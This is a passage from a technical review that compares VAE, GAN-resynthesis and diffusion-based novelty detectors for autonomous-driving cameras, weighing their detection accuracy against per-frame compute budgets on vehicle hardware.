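Reconstruction errors can also come from harmless details. In one of the ordinary braking runs, the VAE's score rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign that the decoder could not rebuild accurately. Cai and Koutsoukos tried weighting the error by a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the monitored network's output. The weights in such a map should fall on the car ahead and not on the sign. With five samples, one method of computing the map added 4.8 ms per frame, lengthened the average delay from 19.8 to 24.0 frames, and produced one false alarm where there had been none. Cai and Koutsoukos regard the longer delay as reasonable because rain slightly beyond the training range hardly affects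 the distance estimate.

### What each score detects

Feng and colleagues trained their detectors separately on 27,519 images from Synthia and 1,870 from a small version of nuScenes. They then set each threshold to catch 95% of the novel items. With recall fixed, F1 depends only on precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

| Kind of novelty | Reconstruction | Latent | Optical flow |
|---|---|---|---|
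| Hazardous motion, Synthia | 0.560 | 0.576 | 0.644 |
| Simulated rain, Synthia | 0.760 | 0.735 | 0.961 |
| Rain added to images, Synthia | 0.666 | 0.647 | 0.969 |
| Rain added to images, nuScenes | 0.775 | 0.659 | 0.819 |

Hazardous motion includes crashes ahead and cars or pedestrians that suddenly enter the lane. On Synthia, dropping the decoder changes F1 by at most 0.025, so it seems to save time with little effect on detection. Neither the full-reconstruction score nor the encoder-only score is much use for detecting rain added to Synthia images, where both have an AUROC below 0.5.

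The loss is larger on the real images from nuScenes. That test has 480 ordinary and 480 rainy images, so random scoring would give an F1 of about 0.66 at this recall. The latent detector does no better than random, while the reconstruction detector clearly beats it. The reconstruction detector even has a higher AUROC than optical flow on this test (0.871 versus 0.834).

Optical flow does much better on Synthia because it leaves out most of the scenery, such as distant buildings, but responds to rain and sudden movements. Hazardous motion was still hard to detect, with more than half of the alarms false.

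Feng and colleagues reduced these false alarms by changing the prior. Optical-flow values cluster tightly around zero, so they replaced the standard Gaussian with narrower ones estimated from the training data. The KL term makes training unstable with such a narrow prior, so they used the squared Wasserstein distance for both training and scoring. For each latent variable, this distance is $\mu_i^2 + (\sigma_i - \sigma_p)^2$, where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the prior. F1 for hazardous motion rose to 0.884. The new formula takes no more arithmetic than the old one, so it should add almost nothing to the run time.

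A motion detector helps little when darkness or fog obscures the camera's view, so Feng and colleagues returned to reconstruction for these conditions. To offset the low errors of plain images, they increased the reconstruction error for images whose entropy, a measure of detail, was below the training average. F1 rose from 0.690 to 0.810 for darkness on Synthia and from 0.761 to 0.861 for fog on nuScenes, but did not improve for fog on Synthia.

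The paper's formula for this correction does not match its description in the text. The formula multiplies the error by the smaller of 1 and the ratio of training entropy to image entropy, which would leave a plain image's score unchanged. An implementation that follows the description would use the larger of the two.

### Moving to another data set

Feng and colleagues also tested detectors trained on one data set on ordinary and novel images from the other. The reconstruction and latent detectors failed badly, with an AUROC around or below 0.5 in six of their eight tests. The reconstruction detector did best when trained on Synthia and tested on nuScenes, although its AUROC still fell by 0.151.

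The optical-flow detector lost at most 0.026 when moved from nuScenes to Synthia and at most 0.064 in the other direction. It lost this little despite using a latent score, so the weak transfer of detectors that use whole colour images probably comes from learning the appearance of the scenery, not from leaving out the decoder. An engineer using whole colour images should expect to retrain either kind of detector for a new city or camera, and to test it there before relying on it.

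An encoder pretrained on more varied images may be another remedy. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares autoencoders with the encoders of large pretrained models such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. It reports better detection with the pretrained encoders, but they are far larger than the four-layer encoders that Feng and colleagues timed.

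### Choosing the latent variables

A latent score also depends on which latent variables it includes. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained a VAE with 30 latent variables and $\beta$ = 1.4 on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. To find the useful variables, they grouped scenes that differed mainly in rain or mainly in brightness. They computed how much each variable's KL term changed between consecutive frames and kept the variables for which this change varied most from scene to scene, which left five of the 30.

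Detection improved when the sum included fewer latent variables. For a VAE with 30 latent variables and $\beta$ = 1, F1 was 95.8% with five selected variables and 85.9% with all 30. Variables that carry little information about the scene mostly add noise.

The selected variables can also show what has changed. One responded most to rain and another to brightness. When the simulated car entered an unfamiliar road in ordinary weather, the overall score triggered an alarm, while the scores for rain and brightness stayed below their thresholds. A car could use this information to choose its response, for example by relying more on radar when rain is the problem.

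The usual alternative is a separate detector for each factor. Ramakrishna and colleagues compared the two approaches on one CPU core of a desktop computer:

| Detector | Time per frame | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One β-VAE, 5 latent variables | 74 ms | 2.49 GB |
| One β-VAE, all 30 latent variables | about 400 ms | – |
| One VAE with reconstruction | 53 ms | 3.6 GB |
| Two VAEs with reconstruction | 57 ms | 7.2 GB |
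| One one-class network | 41 ms | 3.2 GB |
| Two one-class networks | 43 ms | 6.4 GB |

The single β-VAE uses less memory than separate VAEs, and the saving grows with the number of factors. For the 38 labels in nuScenes, Ramakrishna and colleagues project 137 GB for separate VAEs and 11 GB for one β-VAE. However, the β-VAE is slower than full reconstruction, even though it runs no decoder.

The encoder probably accounts for little of the 74 ms. Going from five latent variables to 30 adds about 12 ms per variable. At that rate, five variables take about 60 ms, which leaves about 14 ms for everything else, including the encoder. The KL term for one variable takes only a few arithmetic operations, so most of the time must go into the software that processes each variable after the encoder has finished. Slow scoring code can therefore cancel the time saved by dropping the decoder.

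Choosing the variables also takes work before deployment. The search for a suitable $\beta$ and code length took 14 hours on a computer with four GPUs. A random search picked a different network, and five variables selected from it reached an F1 of only 80.8%. Feng and colleagues retrained the same architecture on another data set and found that a variable could drop out of the most informative group, so the engineer has to repeat the selection, and the tests that depend on it, after every retraining.

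Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, trained a smaller version of such an encoder to imitate the codes of the larger one, while keeping separate latent variables for rain and background. They ran both encoders on the four CPU cores of a Jetson Nano because they assumed another network might be using the GPU. Removing half of the neurons in each layer cut the average running time from 131.8 to 54.3 ms.

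AUROC fell from 97% to about 86% for rain and from 88% to about 80% for background. Even the smaller encoder takes longer than a 33 ms frame period on this hobby board.

### Locating the novelty

A reconstruction detector can show where an image is unusual with almost no extra computation, because it already calculates an error for every pixel and can output those errors as a map before averaging them. A latent score for the whole frame doesn't provide a map. The error map is coarse if the input is small. At 160×120, for example, an obstacle that covers 0.10% of the frame occupies about 19 pixels.

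An encoder can keep some of this information if it outputs a grid of codes instead of one code for the frame. Wellhausen and colleagues trained their encoder on 32×32-pixel patches of ground where the robot had stepped safely. Because the encoder has only convolutional and pooling layers, they could then apply it to a whole image and get a separate code for roughly every four pixels in each direction. An 848×480 image gives a map of about 212×120 scores without a decoder.

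The one-class network tested by Wellhausen and colleagues shows that speed alone is a poor reason to choose an encoder-only design. With colour, depth and surface orientation as input, their autoencoder reached an AUROC of 94.5%, while the four versions of the one-class network averaged between 38% and 62%. They suggest that the one-class network can leave some inputs unused when others are easier to map to a fixed point. The method also treats all safe ground as a single cluster, which is a poor fit for a mixture of grass, sand and asphalt. They did not test the KL score of a VAE on such a grid, so its accuracy there is still unknown.

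The normalizing flow reached an AUROC of 95.1%, only 0.6 points more than the autoencoder, and took 4.6 times as long. The choice of input mattered far more. With colour images alone, the autoencoder's AUROC fell to 39%, worse than guessing, and the best of the other detectors reached 76%. The robot can walk on asphalt but not on concrete walls, and the two look much alike in a colour image.

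## Choosing GAN resynthesis or a diffusion detector

An autoencoder can often rebuild an object that was missing from its training data. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka et al., 2019) found that autoencoders tend to produce a lower-quality copy of the input image, so an unknown object comes out about as well as its surroundings. GAN resynthesis avoids this by rebuilding the scene from class labels alone, and a diffusion detector does so by first adding noise to the input. Both usually need far more computation than a small VAE.

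### Three networks in a row

Lis and colleagues built a detector with three stages: a segmentation network, a GAN generator called pix2pixHD, and a discrepancy network. The discrepancy network compares the camera frame with the generated scene and the class map, then gives each pixel a novelty score.

The discrepancy network uses VGG, a pretrained image classifier, to extract features from both images at several scales, and runs a smaller network on the class map. At each scale, it also computes how similar the two images' features are at each position. A decoder then turns the features and similarity values into a map of scores.

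Training this network requires no examples of unknown objects. Lis and colleagues changed the labels of randomly chosen objects in Cityscapes scenes to other classes, then ran the generator on the altered label maps. If a car is relabelled "vegetation", the generator produces foliage where the car was, and the discrepancy network learns to mark the car's pixels.

The stages have to run one after another, because the generator needs the finished class map and the discrepancy network needs the generator's image. The response time is therefore roughly the sum of all three:

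$$R \approx t_{\text{seg}} + t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{disc}}$$

Only feature extraction from the camera frame can start early. Giving each network its own processor would raise throughput, as in any pipeline, but would not shorten $R$. A monitor that takes its class map from the perception stack avoids a second segmentation pass of length $t_{\text{seg}}$, but still has to wait for the map.

Even comparing the two images takes a lot of computation. VGG16, a common version of VGG, needs roughly 31 billion operations for a 224×224 image. Lis and colleagues worked at 1024×512, which has ten times as many pixels, so running VGG16's convolutional layers on both images would take about 640 billion operations. At its 32-bit peak of 5.2 trillion operations per second, the DRIVE AGX Orin would need at least 0.12 s to run them.

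In one of their variants, the discrepancy network took only the camera frame and the class map as input, so it needed no generator and less computation. On LostAndFound, the dataset of small road obstacles, this variant was less accurate than the full detector but remained competitive. An engineer who is short of time could try it before trying to speed up the generator, although the result would no longer be a generative monitor.

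### Resynthesis timings from 2021

Chan and colleagues timed nine detectors on a Quadro P6000, an NVIDIA workstation GPU from 2016. They measured the time each detector took from image input to per-pixel scores and averaged it over the 100 images in RoadAnomaly21, which are 1280×720 or 2048×1024 pixels.

They also scored the detectors by object, because a pixel-level measure such as AP lets one large animal outweigh many small obstacles. For each true object, they divided the area it shares with the alarm regions touching it by the combined area of both. They adjusted this overlap so that a single alarm region covering two neighbouring objects carries no penalty. An object counts as found if its overlap exceeds a threshold, and an alarm region counts as false if too little of it lies on true objects. The component F1 below combines both kinds of error and is an average over thresholds from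 25% to 75%:

| Detector | Segmentation network | Time per image | Component F1, RoadAnomaly21 | Component F1, RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | DeepLabv3+ | 1.17 s | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Image resynthesis | PSPNet | 1.43 s | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| SynBoost | DeepLabv3+ | 2.09 s | 11.5% | 40.4% |
| Maximised entropy | DeepLabv3+ | 1.07 s | 34.5% | 54.2% |

Maximum softmax, the simplest of these detectors, subtracts the probability of the most likely class from 1, so segmentation takes nearly all of its 1.17 s. SynBoost extends the method of Lis and colleagues by giving the discrepancy network two extra maps that show how uncertain the segmentation network is at each pixel. SynBoost and maximum softmax used the same segmentation network, so the 0.92 s difference between them is a fair estimate of the time the generator and the discrepancy network add. This comparison doesn't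 work for image resynthesis because it ran on the lighter PSPNet.

SynBoost's extra maps take little computation, and it detected small obstacles much better than image resynthesis did. At an overlap threshold of 50%, image resynthesis found 54 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 and produced 773 false alarm regions, while SynBoost found 203 and produced 363. Some of this improvement may come from SynBoost's stronger segmentation network and its training on objects outside the Cityscapes classes, rather than from the maps. Both detectors' results are probably optimistic, because Chan and colleagues chose each detector's pixel threshold to give the best result on the test images.

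The last row of the table is the real difficulty for GAN resynthesis. The maximised-entropy detector has no generator. Its designers retrained the segmentation network to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes on objects taken from COCO, a set of everyday photographs. It took about half as long as SynBoost and did better on both tracks. Retraining lowered the network's segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes only slightly, from 90.3% to 89.3%. (Its lead of 0.1 s over maximum softmax probably means nothing, because the two do almost the same arithmetic.)

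GAN resynthesis was already behind in 2021 on both speed and detection. The version by Lis and colleagues still has two practical advantages. It doesn't require changes to the segmentation network, and it doesn't need a collection of objects to stand in for unknown ones.

Newer hardware has done little to change this for vehicles. The P6000 peaks at about 12 trillion 32-bit operations per second, more than twice as many as the DRIVE AGX Orin, so the 2021 code would probably run slower in a car unless someone converted it to lower precision. A desktop RTX 4090 peaks at about 83 trillion, but if the running time fell in proportion, image resynthesis would still take about 0.2 s per frame.

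Most newer detectors don't use a generator. *LARAD* (2026) presents a road-anomaly detector built as a single compact network and reports 73 ms per frame on an RTX 4090. It lists 217 ms for the RPL detector and 277 ms for S2M, both on an RTX A5000 workstation card. Because the hardware differs, this is only a rough comparison. The PixOOD detector that de Martino and colleagues accelerated is also non-generative, and it takes 13.3 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, which is less time than any of these on a much smaller computer.

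### Why diffusion reconstruction is slow

A diffusion detector that works by reconstruction first mixes noise into the input up to some level $t$. The noise should drown out an unknown object, so that a denoiser trained only on ordinary data fills the gap with something ordinary. The detector then removes the noise in small steps. With $a_t$ again the share of the original's squared size that remains at level $t$, one step is

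$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{a_{t-1}}{a_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-a_t/a_{t-1}}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\hat\varepsilon(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon(x_t,t)$ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, $z$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ is its scale, which is zero in the last step. After $t$ steps, the detector compares the result with the original input.

Each step starts from the previous step's output, so the $t$ passes through the denoiser cannot run in parallel. *Don't Just Impute, Detect* (2026) measured the running time on an RTX 3090, for batches of 256 short stretches of sensor data. Fifty steps took 240.5 ms and ten took 44.2 ms, or between 4 and 5 ms per step. Two networks that did the same job in a single pass took 0.85 and 1.67 ms. The data were sensor readings, not images, but running time should grow nearly in proportion to the number of steps for any denoiser.

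Choosing $t$ is hard even with unlimited time. According to *InvAD* (2025), a paper on industrial and medical images, strong noise damages ordinary regions and causes false alarms, while weak noise lets the denoiser restore the anomaly too well. The right amount of noise probably depends on the unknown object's size and contrast, which nobody knows in advance.

### Scoring the noise estimate

The sequential steps are unnecessary if the detector examines the denoiser's noise estimate and never rebuilds the input. This works because the estimate contains information about which inputs are likely. For a well-trained denoiser,

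$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\hat\varepsilon(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the density of ordinary data after noising. The left side is the direction in which the noisy input would become more likely fastest. Statisticians call it the score, and training a network to estimate it is score matching.

For an ordinary input, the direction back to likely data is roughly opposite to the noise the detector has just added. The likely data nearest to an unfamiliar input may lie in another direction, so the detector's noise estimate differs from the noise it added.

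The denoising passes at different noise levels don't depend on each other, so the detector can make every noisy version directly from the clean input and run them all through the denoiser as one batch.

Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, used this approach in a detector called DOoD, which adds noise to features from a segmentation network and not to pixels. Earlier detectors of this type scored the squared difference between the real and estimated noise. DOoD scores only the angle between them:

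$$s_{\text{dir}}(x) = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\frac{\hat\varepsilon_t\cdot\varepsilon_t}{\|\hat\varepsilon_t\|\,\|\varepsilon_t\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the noise levels, and the square root gives more weight to the noisier ones. Suppose the estimate points in the right direction but is half as long as the real noise. The squared difference is then a quarter of the noise's squared length, which looks like evidence of novelty, while the cosine is still 1.

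Galesso and colleagues compared the three kinds of score on the same kind of features. RoadAnomaly is the set of 60 photographs that Lis and colleagues collected, and Fishyscapes Static consists of street scenes with unknown objects pasted in. The figures are AP, either at the lowest noise level or at whichever level worked best:

| Score | Denoiser passes | RoadAnomaly: lowest level | RoadAnomaly: best level | Static: lowest level | Static: best level |
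|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | $t$, in sequence | 52.5% | 84.6% | 58.7% | 71.1% |
| Squared noise difference | 1 | 78.9% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Noise direction | 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 76.5% |

Reconstruction was worse in every column, and its best results needed more than one pass. An engineer can therefore drop it without losing detection performance, at least on features of this kind. The "best level" columns overstate how well reconstruction would do in practice, because a designer could find that level only by looking at test results. The directional score needs no such search, because it worked best at the lowest level on both sets.

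The denoiser's architecture also affects speed and detection. Most diffusion models use a U-Net, a convolutional network that combines information from neighbouring positions. DOoD uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes one feature vector at a time. A U-Net can use the surroundings of an unknown object to estimate the noise correctly, and the detector can then miss the object. In a direct comparison on RoadAnomaly, the MLP reached an AP of 84.7% and the U-Net 67.3%. Galesso and colleagues also simplified how the MLP receives the noise level, which made inference 17% faster on average without hurting detection.

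### How many noise levels to use

DOoD normally adds up scores from the 25 lowest noise levels, but a designer can use fewer to save time. On RoadAnomaly, AP was 86.1% with five levels, 87.9% with ten and 89.1% with 25. When Galesso and colleagues repeated the test on ten random selections of 90% of the images, the AP of the 25-level version had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The 1.2-point difference in AP between ten levels and 25 is not much larger than that standard deviation.

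In a timing test on an RTX 3090, the segmentation-based detector RbA was faster than both the diffusion detector DOoD and cDNP, which compares each feature with stored training features. DOoD took longer than cDNP when it used all its levels, and about as long as earlier methods when it used five. These results are not very encouraging for use in a vehicle, because even RbA needed 183 ms per image on an A100 in the test by Zheng and colleagues. The two tests may have used different image sizes, so that figure is only a rough guide to DOoD's speed.

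A rough count of operations helps to separate the denoiser's cost from that of the segmentation network. The denoiser has 12 blocks with two linear layers each. If each feature has 768 numbers, these layers contain at least 14 million weights. A 1280×720 image divided into 16×16-pixel patches gives 3,600 features, so each noise level takes about 0.1 trillion operations. The table shows the shortest possible times on the GPU of a DRIVE AGX Orin, using its peak rates of 5.2 trillion 32-bit and 167 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

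| Noise levels | AP, RoadAnomaly | Denoiser operations | Minimum time, 32-bit | Minimum time, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.1% | 0.5 trillion | 98 ms | 3 ms |
| 10 | 87.9% | 1.0 trillion | 196 ms | 6 ms |
| 25 | 89.1% | 2.5 trillion | 490 ms | 15 ms |

Actual times would be longer, since networks rarely reach the peak rate. The 8-bit times would also double if NVIDIA's figure applies only to networks with half their weights set to zero, as its highest figure for the related Jetson module does. Running the levels in parallel saves time only when a single level would leave part of the GPU idle, because the number of operations stays the same. A GPU that also runs perception may have little idle capacity.

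On this estimate, a 32-bit DOoD with five levels cannot meet a 33 ms frame period on the Orin. An 8-bit version might, if the perception stack supplies the features. Rounding to 8 bits could disturb the small angles that the score depends on, so its effect on detection needs a separate test.

A single noise level is also worth testing. It would take at least 20 ms in 32-bit arithmetic or 0.6 ms in 8-bit. With one level, the directional score reached an AP of 86.7% on RoadAnomaly, slightly higher than the five-level version in the timing comparison. The two APs come from separate experiments, and the timed version combines the directional score with a second one, so one level is not necessarily better than five, but the difference is probably small.

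The second score is the segmentation network's own uncertainty, which DOoD averages with the diffusion score. On RoadAnomaly, uncertainty alone gave an AP of 63.5%, diffusion alone 87.1% and the average 89.1%. Averaging adds almost no computation if the segmentation network is already running. On Fishyscapes Static, however, it improved AP from 75.2% to 79.3% but worsened FPR95 from 3.9% to 6.5%.

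Memory is less of an obstacle. DOoD used 1.87 GB of GPU memory at all three settings, compared with 4.58 GB for cDNP and 1.30 GB for RbA.

### Small obstacles

How useful DOoD is depends heavily on the size of the unknown object. These are pixel-level results from the two tracks of the benchmark by Chan and colleagues:

| Detector | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | FPR95 | AP, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
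| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 25.9% | 37.2% | 4.7% |
| SynBoost | 56.4% | 61.9% | 70.3% | 3.1% |
| DOoD | 90.8% | 8.4% | 64.3% | 2.6% |
| RbA | 86.1% | 15.9% | 87.9% | 3.3% |

DOoD far outperforms both GAN detectors on RoadAnomaly21, where the unknown objects are often large. On small obstacles, its AP is lower than SynBoost's, and RbA, which generates nothing, scores well above both. Galesso and colleagues attribute DOoD's weakness on small obstacles to the low resolution of the feature map. In a 1280×720 image, an obstacle covering 0.10% of the frame occupies about 920 pixels, less than the area of four 16×16 patches.

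This matters for the stopping calculation because an obstacle still looks small when it is far enough away for the car to stop. A monitor that detects a mattress only once the mattress fills much of the image may meet its frame deadline and still raise the alarm too late for the car to stop.

DOoD is better suited to adverse conditions. On WD-Pascal, a set of road scenes in such conditions, it reached an AP of 81.6%, compared with 73.0% for RbA and 68.6% for cDNP.

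### One-step detectors from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on diffusion detectors tries to reduce the number of passes, often for industrial inspection. InvAD runs the diffusion process from a clean image towards noise in a few steps and computes its score from the end point. It does not need to rebuild the image, and the designer does not need to tune the amount of noise.

*One-Step Diffusion with Inverse Residual Fields for Unsupervised Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses a single diffusion step. The detector applies a diffusion transformer to image features at one fixed noise level, 500 out of 1,000, and runs nearly twice as fast as InvAD on an RTX 5880 Ada workstation card. Another detector, OmiAD, uses distillation, in which a fast network learns to do in one step what a slower one does in many.

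*Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2025) gets an anomaly map directly from the diffusion model. It reports an F1 score 7% higher than the next best method's on MVTec-AD, a standard set of photographs of manufactured goods, and 13% higher on 3D-printed material.

These results may not carry over to driving. A factory camera repeatedly sees the same kind of part, and the defect is usually a scratch or a missing piece. Galesso and colleagues note that street images are larger, so a diffusion model can't be applied to them directly, and that their variety makes ordinary scenes harder to model.

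In the simplest case, *SCOPED* scores a whole frame with one pass through the denoiser and one Jacobian–vector product. The product measures how the denoiser's output changes when the input moves slightly in a given direction, and it usually takes about as much compute as another pass or two. *SCOPED* reports results that match or beat other methods on four image benchmarks. Because it gives one number per image, it would be better suited to detecting fog or heavy rain than a box in the road.

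*Autoregressive Denoising Score Matching is a Good Video Anomaly Detector* (2025) reports the most useful timing for camera video. Its network has 130 million weights and scores a sequence of eight frames in under 20 ms on an RTX 4090. With an object detector added, the system runs at about 35 frames per second, or 29 ms per result. That fits within a 33 ms frame period, but on a desktop card that wasn't also running a perception stack. The method is also designed for surveillance footage, where the camera usually stays still, whereas almost every pixel changes from frame to frame in video from a moving car.

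A detector that needs few passes can still be slow. *CLIP Meets Diffusion* (2025) uses a large pretrained diffusion model to extract features and needs only a few passes in total. It is six to eight times as fast as an earlier detector, WinCLIP, which takes 4.8 s per image on an A100 in its fastest setting, so the newer detector would still need 0.6 to 0.8 s per image.

One-step scoring also works on sensor data. *FirstDiff* (Boudaghi, Nemati and Zare, 2026) adds noise to a window of 96 readings from each sensor and runs the denoiser once, instead of running the full series of denoising steps. It then compares the predicted noise with predictions on ordinary data, using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between sensors. The paper reports state-of-the-art detection on five public data sets. A single pass over an image would take far more computation, because a 1280×720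 colour image holds 2.8 million numbers, while a 96-reading window from 50 sensors holds 4,800.

*AnoF-Diff* (2025) applies a similar idea to the forces on a robot's tool. It averages several one-step scores computed in parallel, which reduces the effect of any single draw of noise. A vehicle monitor could do the same, but each added draw would require one more pass.

### What could fit in 33 to 40 ms

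GAN resynthesis is the easiest to rule out. At 1.43 s per image, it would have to run 36 times faster to fit a 40 ms frame period and 43 times faster to fit 33 ms. Even if the perception stack supplied the class map, SynBoost would still add 0.92 s, which is 28 times a full 33 ms period and 69 times the 13.3 ms left for the monitor in the single-camera example. A much smaller generator at low resolution might come close to fitting, but it would probably miss the small obstacles for which SynBoost is most useful.

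Diffusion with many sequential steps is also unrealistic for images. A 13.3 ms budget leaves 0.27 ms for each of 50 passes, and a denoiser that fast would have to be tiny.

Scoring the noise estimate at one to ten levels is the most plausible generative option, but only if the denoiser works on features that perception has already computed. In 8-bit arithmetic, it would need at least 0.6 to 6 ms on the Orin. A one-step detector with its own large network is less promising. The video detector takes 20 ms on an RTX 4090, which has about 16 times the Orin's peak 32-bit rate, so without heavy compression it would very likely miss a 40 ms deadline in a car.

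All the measured times for GAN and diffusion detectors here come from desktop, workstation or data-centre GPUs. Even *Don't Just Impute, Detect*, which is about anomaly detection on small devices, used one core of a server processor as a stand-in for an embedded board. PixOOD has the fastest result on an embedded module, but it doesn't use a generative model.

An engineer who still wants a diffusion detector can find out quickly whether it will fit, by timing one denoiser pass on the target computer with perception running. If the monitor has $b$ milliseconds, extracting features takes $t_{\text{feat}}$ and one noise level takes $c$, the number of levels it can afford is at least

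$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{b - t_{\text{feat}}}{c} \right\rfloor$$

With $b$ = 13.3 ms, features that take no extra time and 2 ms per level, $N$ is 6. Running the levels as a batch may allow a few more. If $N$ is zero, the engineer needs a smaller denoiser or fewer features, because the directional score already works with a single level.

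## Reusing the perception network's encoder

The perception stack has to compute features from every camera frame anyway. A monitor that takes these features as input needs no encoder of its own, only a small extra network called a head. The time it adds per image falls accordingly:

$$t_{\text{separate}} = t_{\text{enc}} + t_{\text{head}} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{shared}} = t_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the hypothetical 12 ms monitor spends 9 ms per image in its encoder and 3 ms in its head. Processing one frame from each of six cameras takes 72 ms if the monitor runs its own encoder and 18 ms if it reuses the perception network's. At 25 frames per second, perception leaves 20 ms for the monitor, so only the shared version is fast enough. At 30 frames per second, even the shared version is too slow.

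The head can't start until the perception network's encoder has finished. With a single camera, a head that runs after the whole perception stack produces its result after 23 ms, compared with 32 ms for the separate monitor. The head could instead run straight after the encoder, but on a shared GPU that would delay the object detections by up to 3 ms.

### A steering network that is also a VAE

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, trained a VAE whose code includes the steering command. Its encoder takes a 200×66 colour image and outputs a mean and a variance for each of 25 latent variables. One of these had to match the curvature of the path that a human driver took, and the decoder rebuilt the image from all 25. The training loss was

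$$\mathcal{L} = 0.033\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{steer}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where the three terms are the squared steering error, the absolute pixel difference and the usual KL term.

To score a frame, the monitor draws 20 codes and decodes them all. It then computes the mean $m_p$ and standard deviation $s_p$ of each pixel value $p$ over the 20 reconstructions, and averages over all $M$ values:

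$$D(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{p=1}^{M}\frac{|x_p - m_p|}{s_p}$$

Dividing by $s_p$ gives less weight to pixels that the model cannot reconstruct consistently.

Amini and colleagues trained the network on daytime driving around Boston and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. The monitor then flagged 97% of night frames and all frames from a camera with a white-balance fault. Both conditions change the entire image, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch an obstacle. At this threshold, the monitor also flags 5% of the training frames by definition, or 1.5 frames per second at the camera's rate of 30.

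Steering became slightly less accurate. The validation loss was about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for a nearly identical network that only steered. Amini and colleagues report the increase as 14% and consider it small because it corresponds to a mean error of 1.4 degrees at the steering wheel.

Sharing the encoder saves very little computation in this design. Based on the published layer sizes, the encoder needs about 28 million multiplications. The decoder mirrors it and runs 20 times, for a total of about 560 million, so a separate encoder would have added only 5%. With one sample instead of 20, sharing would save half the computation. Even then, the saving would hardly matter because the network is so small. At the peak 32-bit rate of the DRIVE AGX Orin's GPU, all 20 decoder passes would take about 0.2 ms. Actual times would be longer. Amini and colleagues describe their 20-sample version as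 real-time but give no running time.

The encoder also outputs a variance for the steering command, which provides a useful signal without any decoding. The mean uncertainty was 18 times as high for the worst steering predictions as for the best.

### Rebuilding only the road

JSRNet, which Vojir, Sipka and colleagues (2021) describe in *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling*, attaches a decoder to a segmentation network that is already in use. That network's weights stay fixed, so adding the monitor cannot make segmentation worse.

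The head first compresses the features to four numbers at each position. A decoder then tries to rebuild the camera image from them. This bottleneck is large enough for the appearance of a road but too small for everything else in a street. The training loss exaggerates the difference by rewarding good reconstruction of the road and bad reconstruction of everything else:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \underset{\text{road}}{\text{mean}}\,\max(0,\,e-\xi) \;+\; \underset{\text{not road}}{\text{mean}}\,\max(0,\,1-e-\xi)$$

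Here $e$ is the reconstruction error at a pixel, from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ = 0.001 is a small tolerance. The error comes from structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in 11×11-pixel windows. (The paper's formula has SSIM itself where $e$ stands here. SSIM is highest for identical images, so anyone who implements the formula literally would train the decoder to rebuild the road badly.)

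Two more convolutional blocks combine the error map with the segmentation network's 19 class scores and classify each pixel as road or anomaly. To simulate obstacles during training, Vojir and colleagues covered parts of the road with up to ten random polygons filled with plain colour or pieces of the surroundings.

Averaged over four data sets, the segmentation network's own scores gave an AP of 31.9%, the reconstruction error alone 62.2%, and the complete detector 82.9%. The complete detector's AP fell to 60.9% without the artificial obstacles and to 69.5% with a squared difference in place of SSIM. The second result matters for the VAE monitors described earlier, most of which score squared differences.

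Sources disagree about how much computation this design needs. Vojir and colleagues describe JSRNet's added computation and memory as minimal, while *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists it among reconstruction methods that tend to need too much computation for real-time use. Neither gives a running time for JSRNet to support its claim.

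The layer sizes give a rough estimate of the computation required. If the features have a sixteenth of the image's width and height, the head needs about 0.1 trillion operations for a 2048×1024 image. The ResNet-101 encoder it shares needs at least six times as many. On the Orin's GPU, the head would take at least 20 ms in 32-bit arithmetic, which exceeds the 13.3 ms budget, and at least 0.6 ms in 8-bit.

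JSRNet has also done much worse in later tests. In the comparison by Galesso and colleagues, its AP was 33.6% on RoadAnomaly21 and 28.1% on RoadObstacle21. A model of the road alone is a poor fit for RoadAnomaly21, where unknown objects can be anywhere, but RoadObstacle21 contains only obstacles on the road. Vojíř and colleagues report false alarms on long cracks and lane markings, and worse detection through dirty windows. *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches* (Vojíř and Matas, 2023) describes a successor, DaCUP, with a new bottleneck that can represent more varied road surfaces.

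### Denoising one feature at a time

The diffusion detector DOoD takes one feature per image patch from a segmentation transformer, adds noise to it and scores the direction of the denoiser's estimate. It never converts the features back to pixels.

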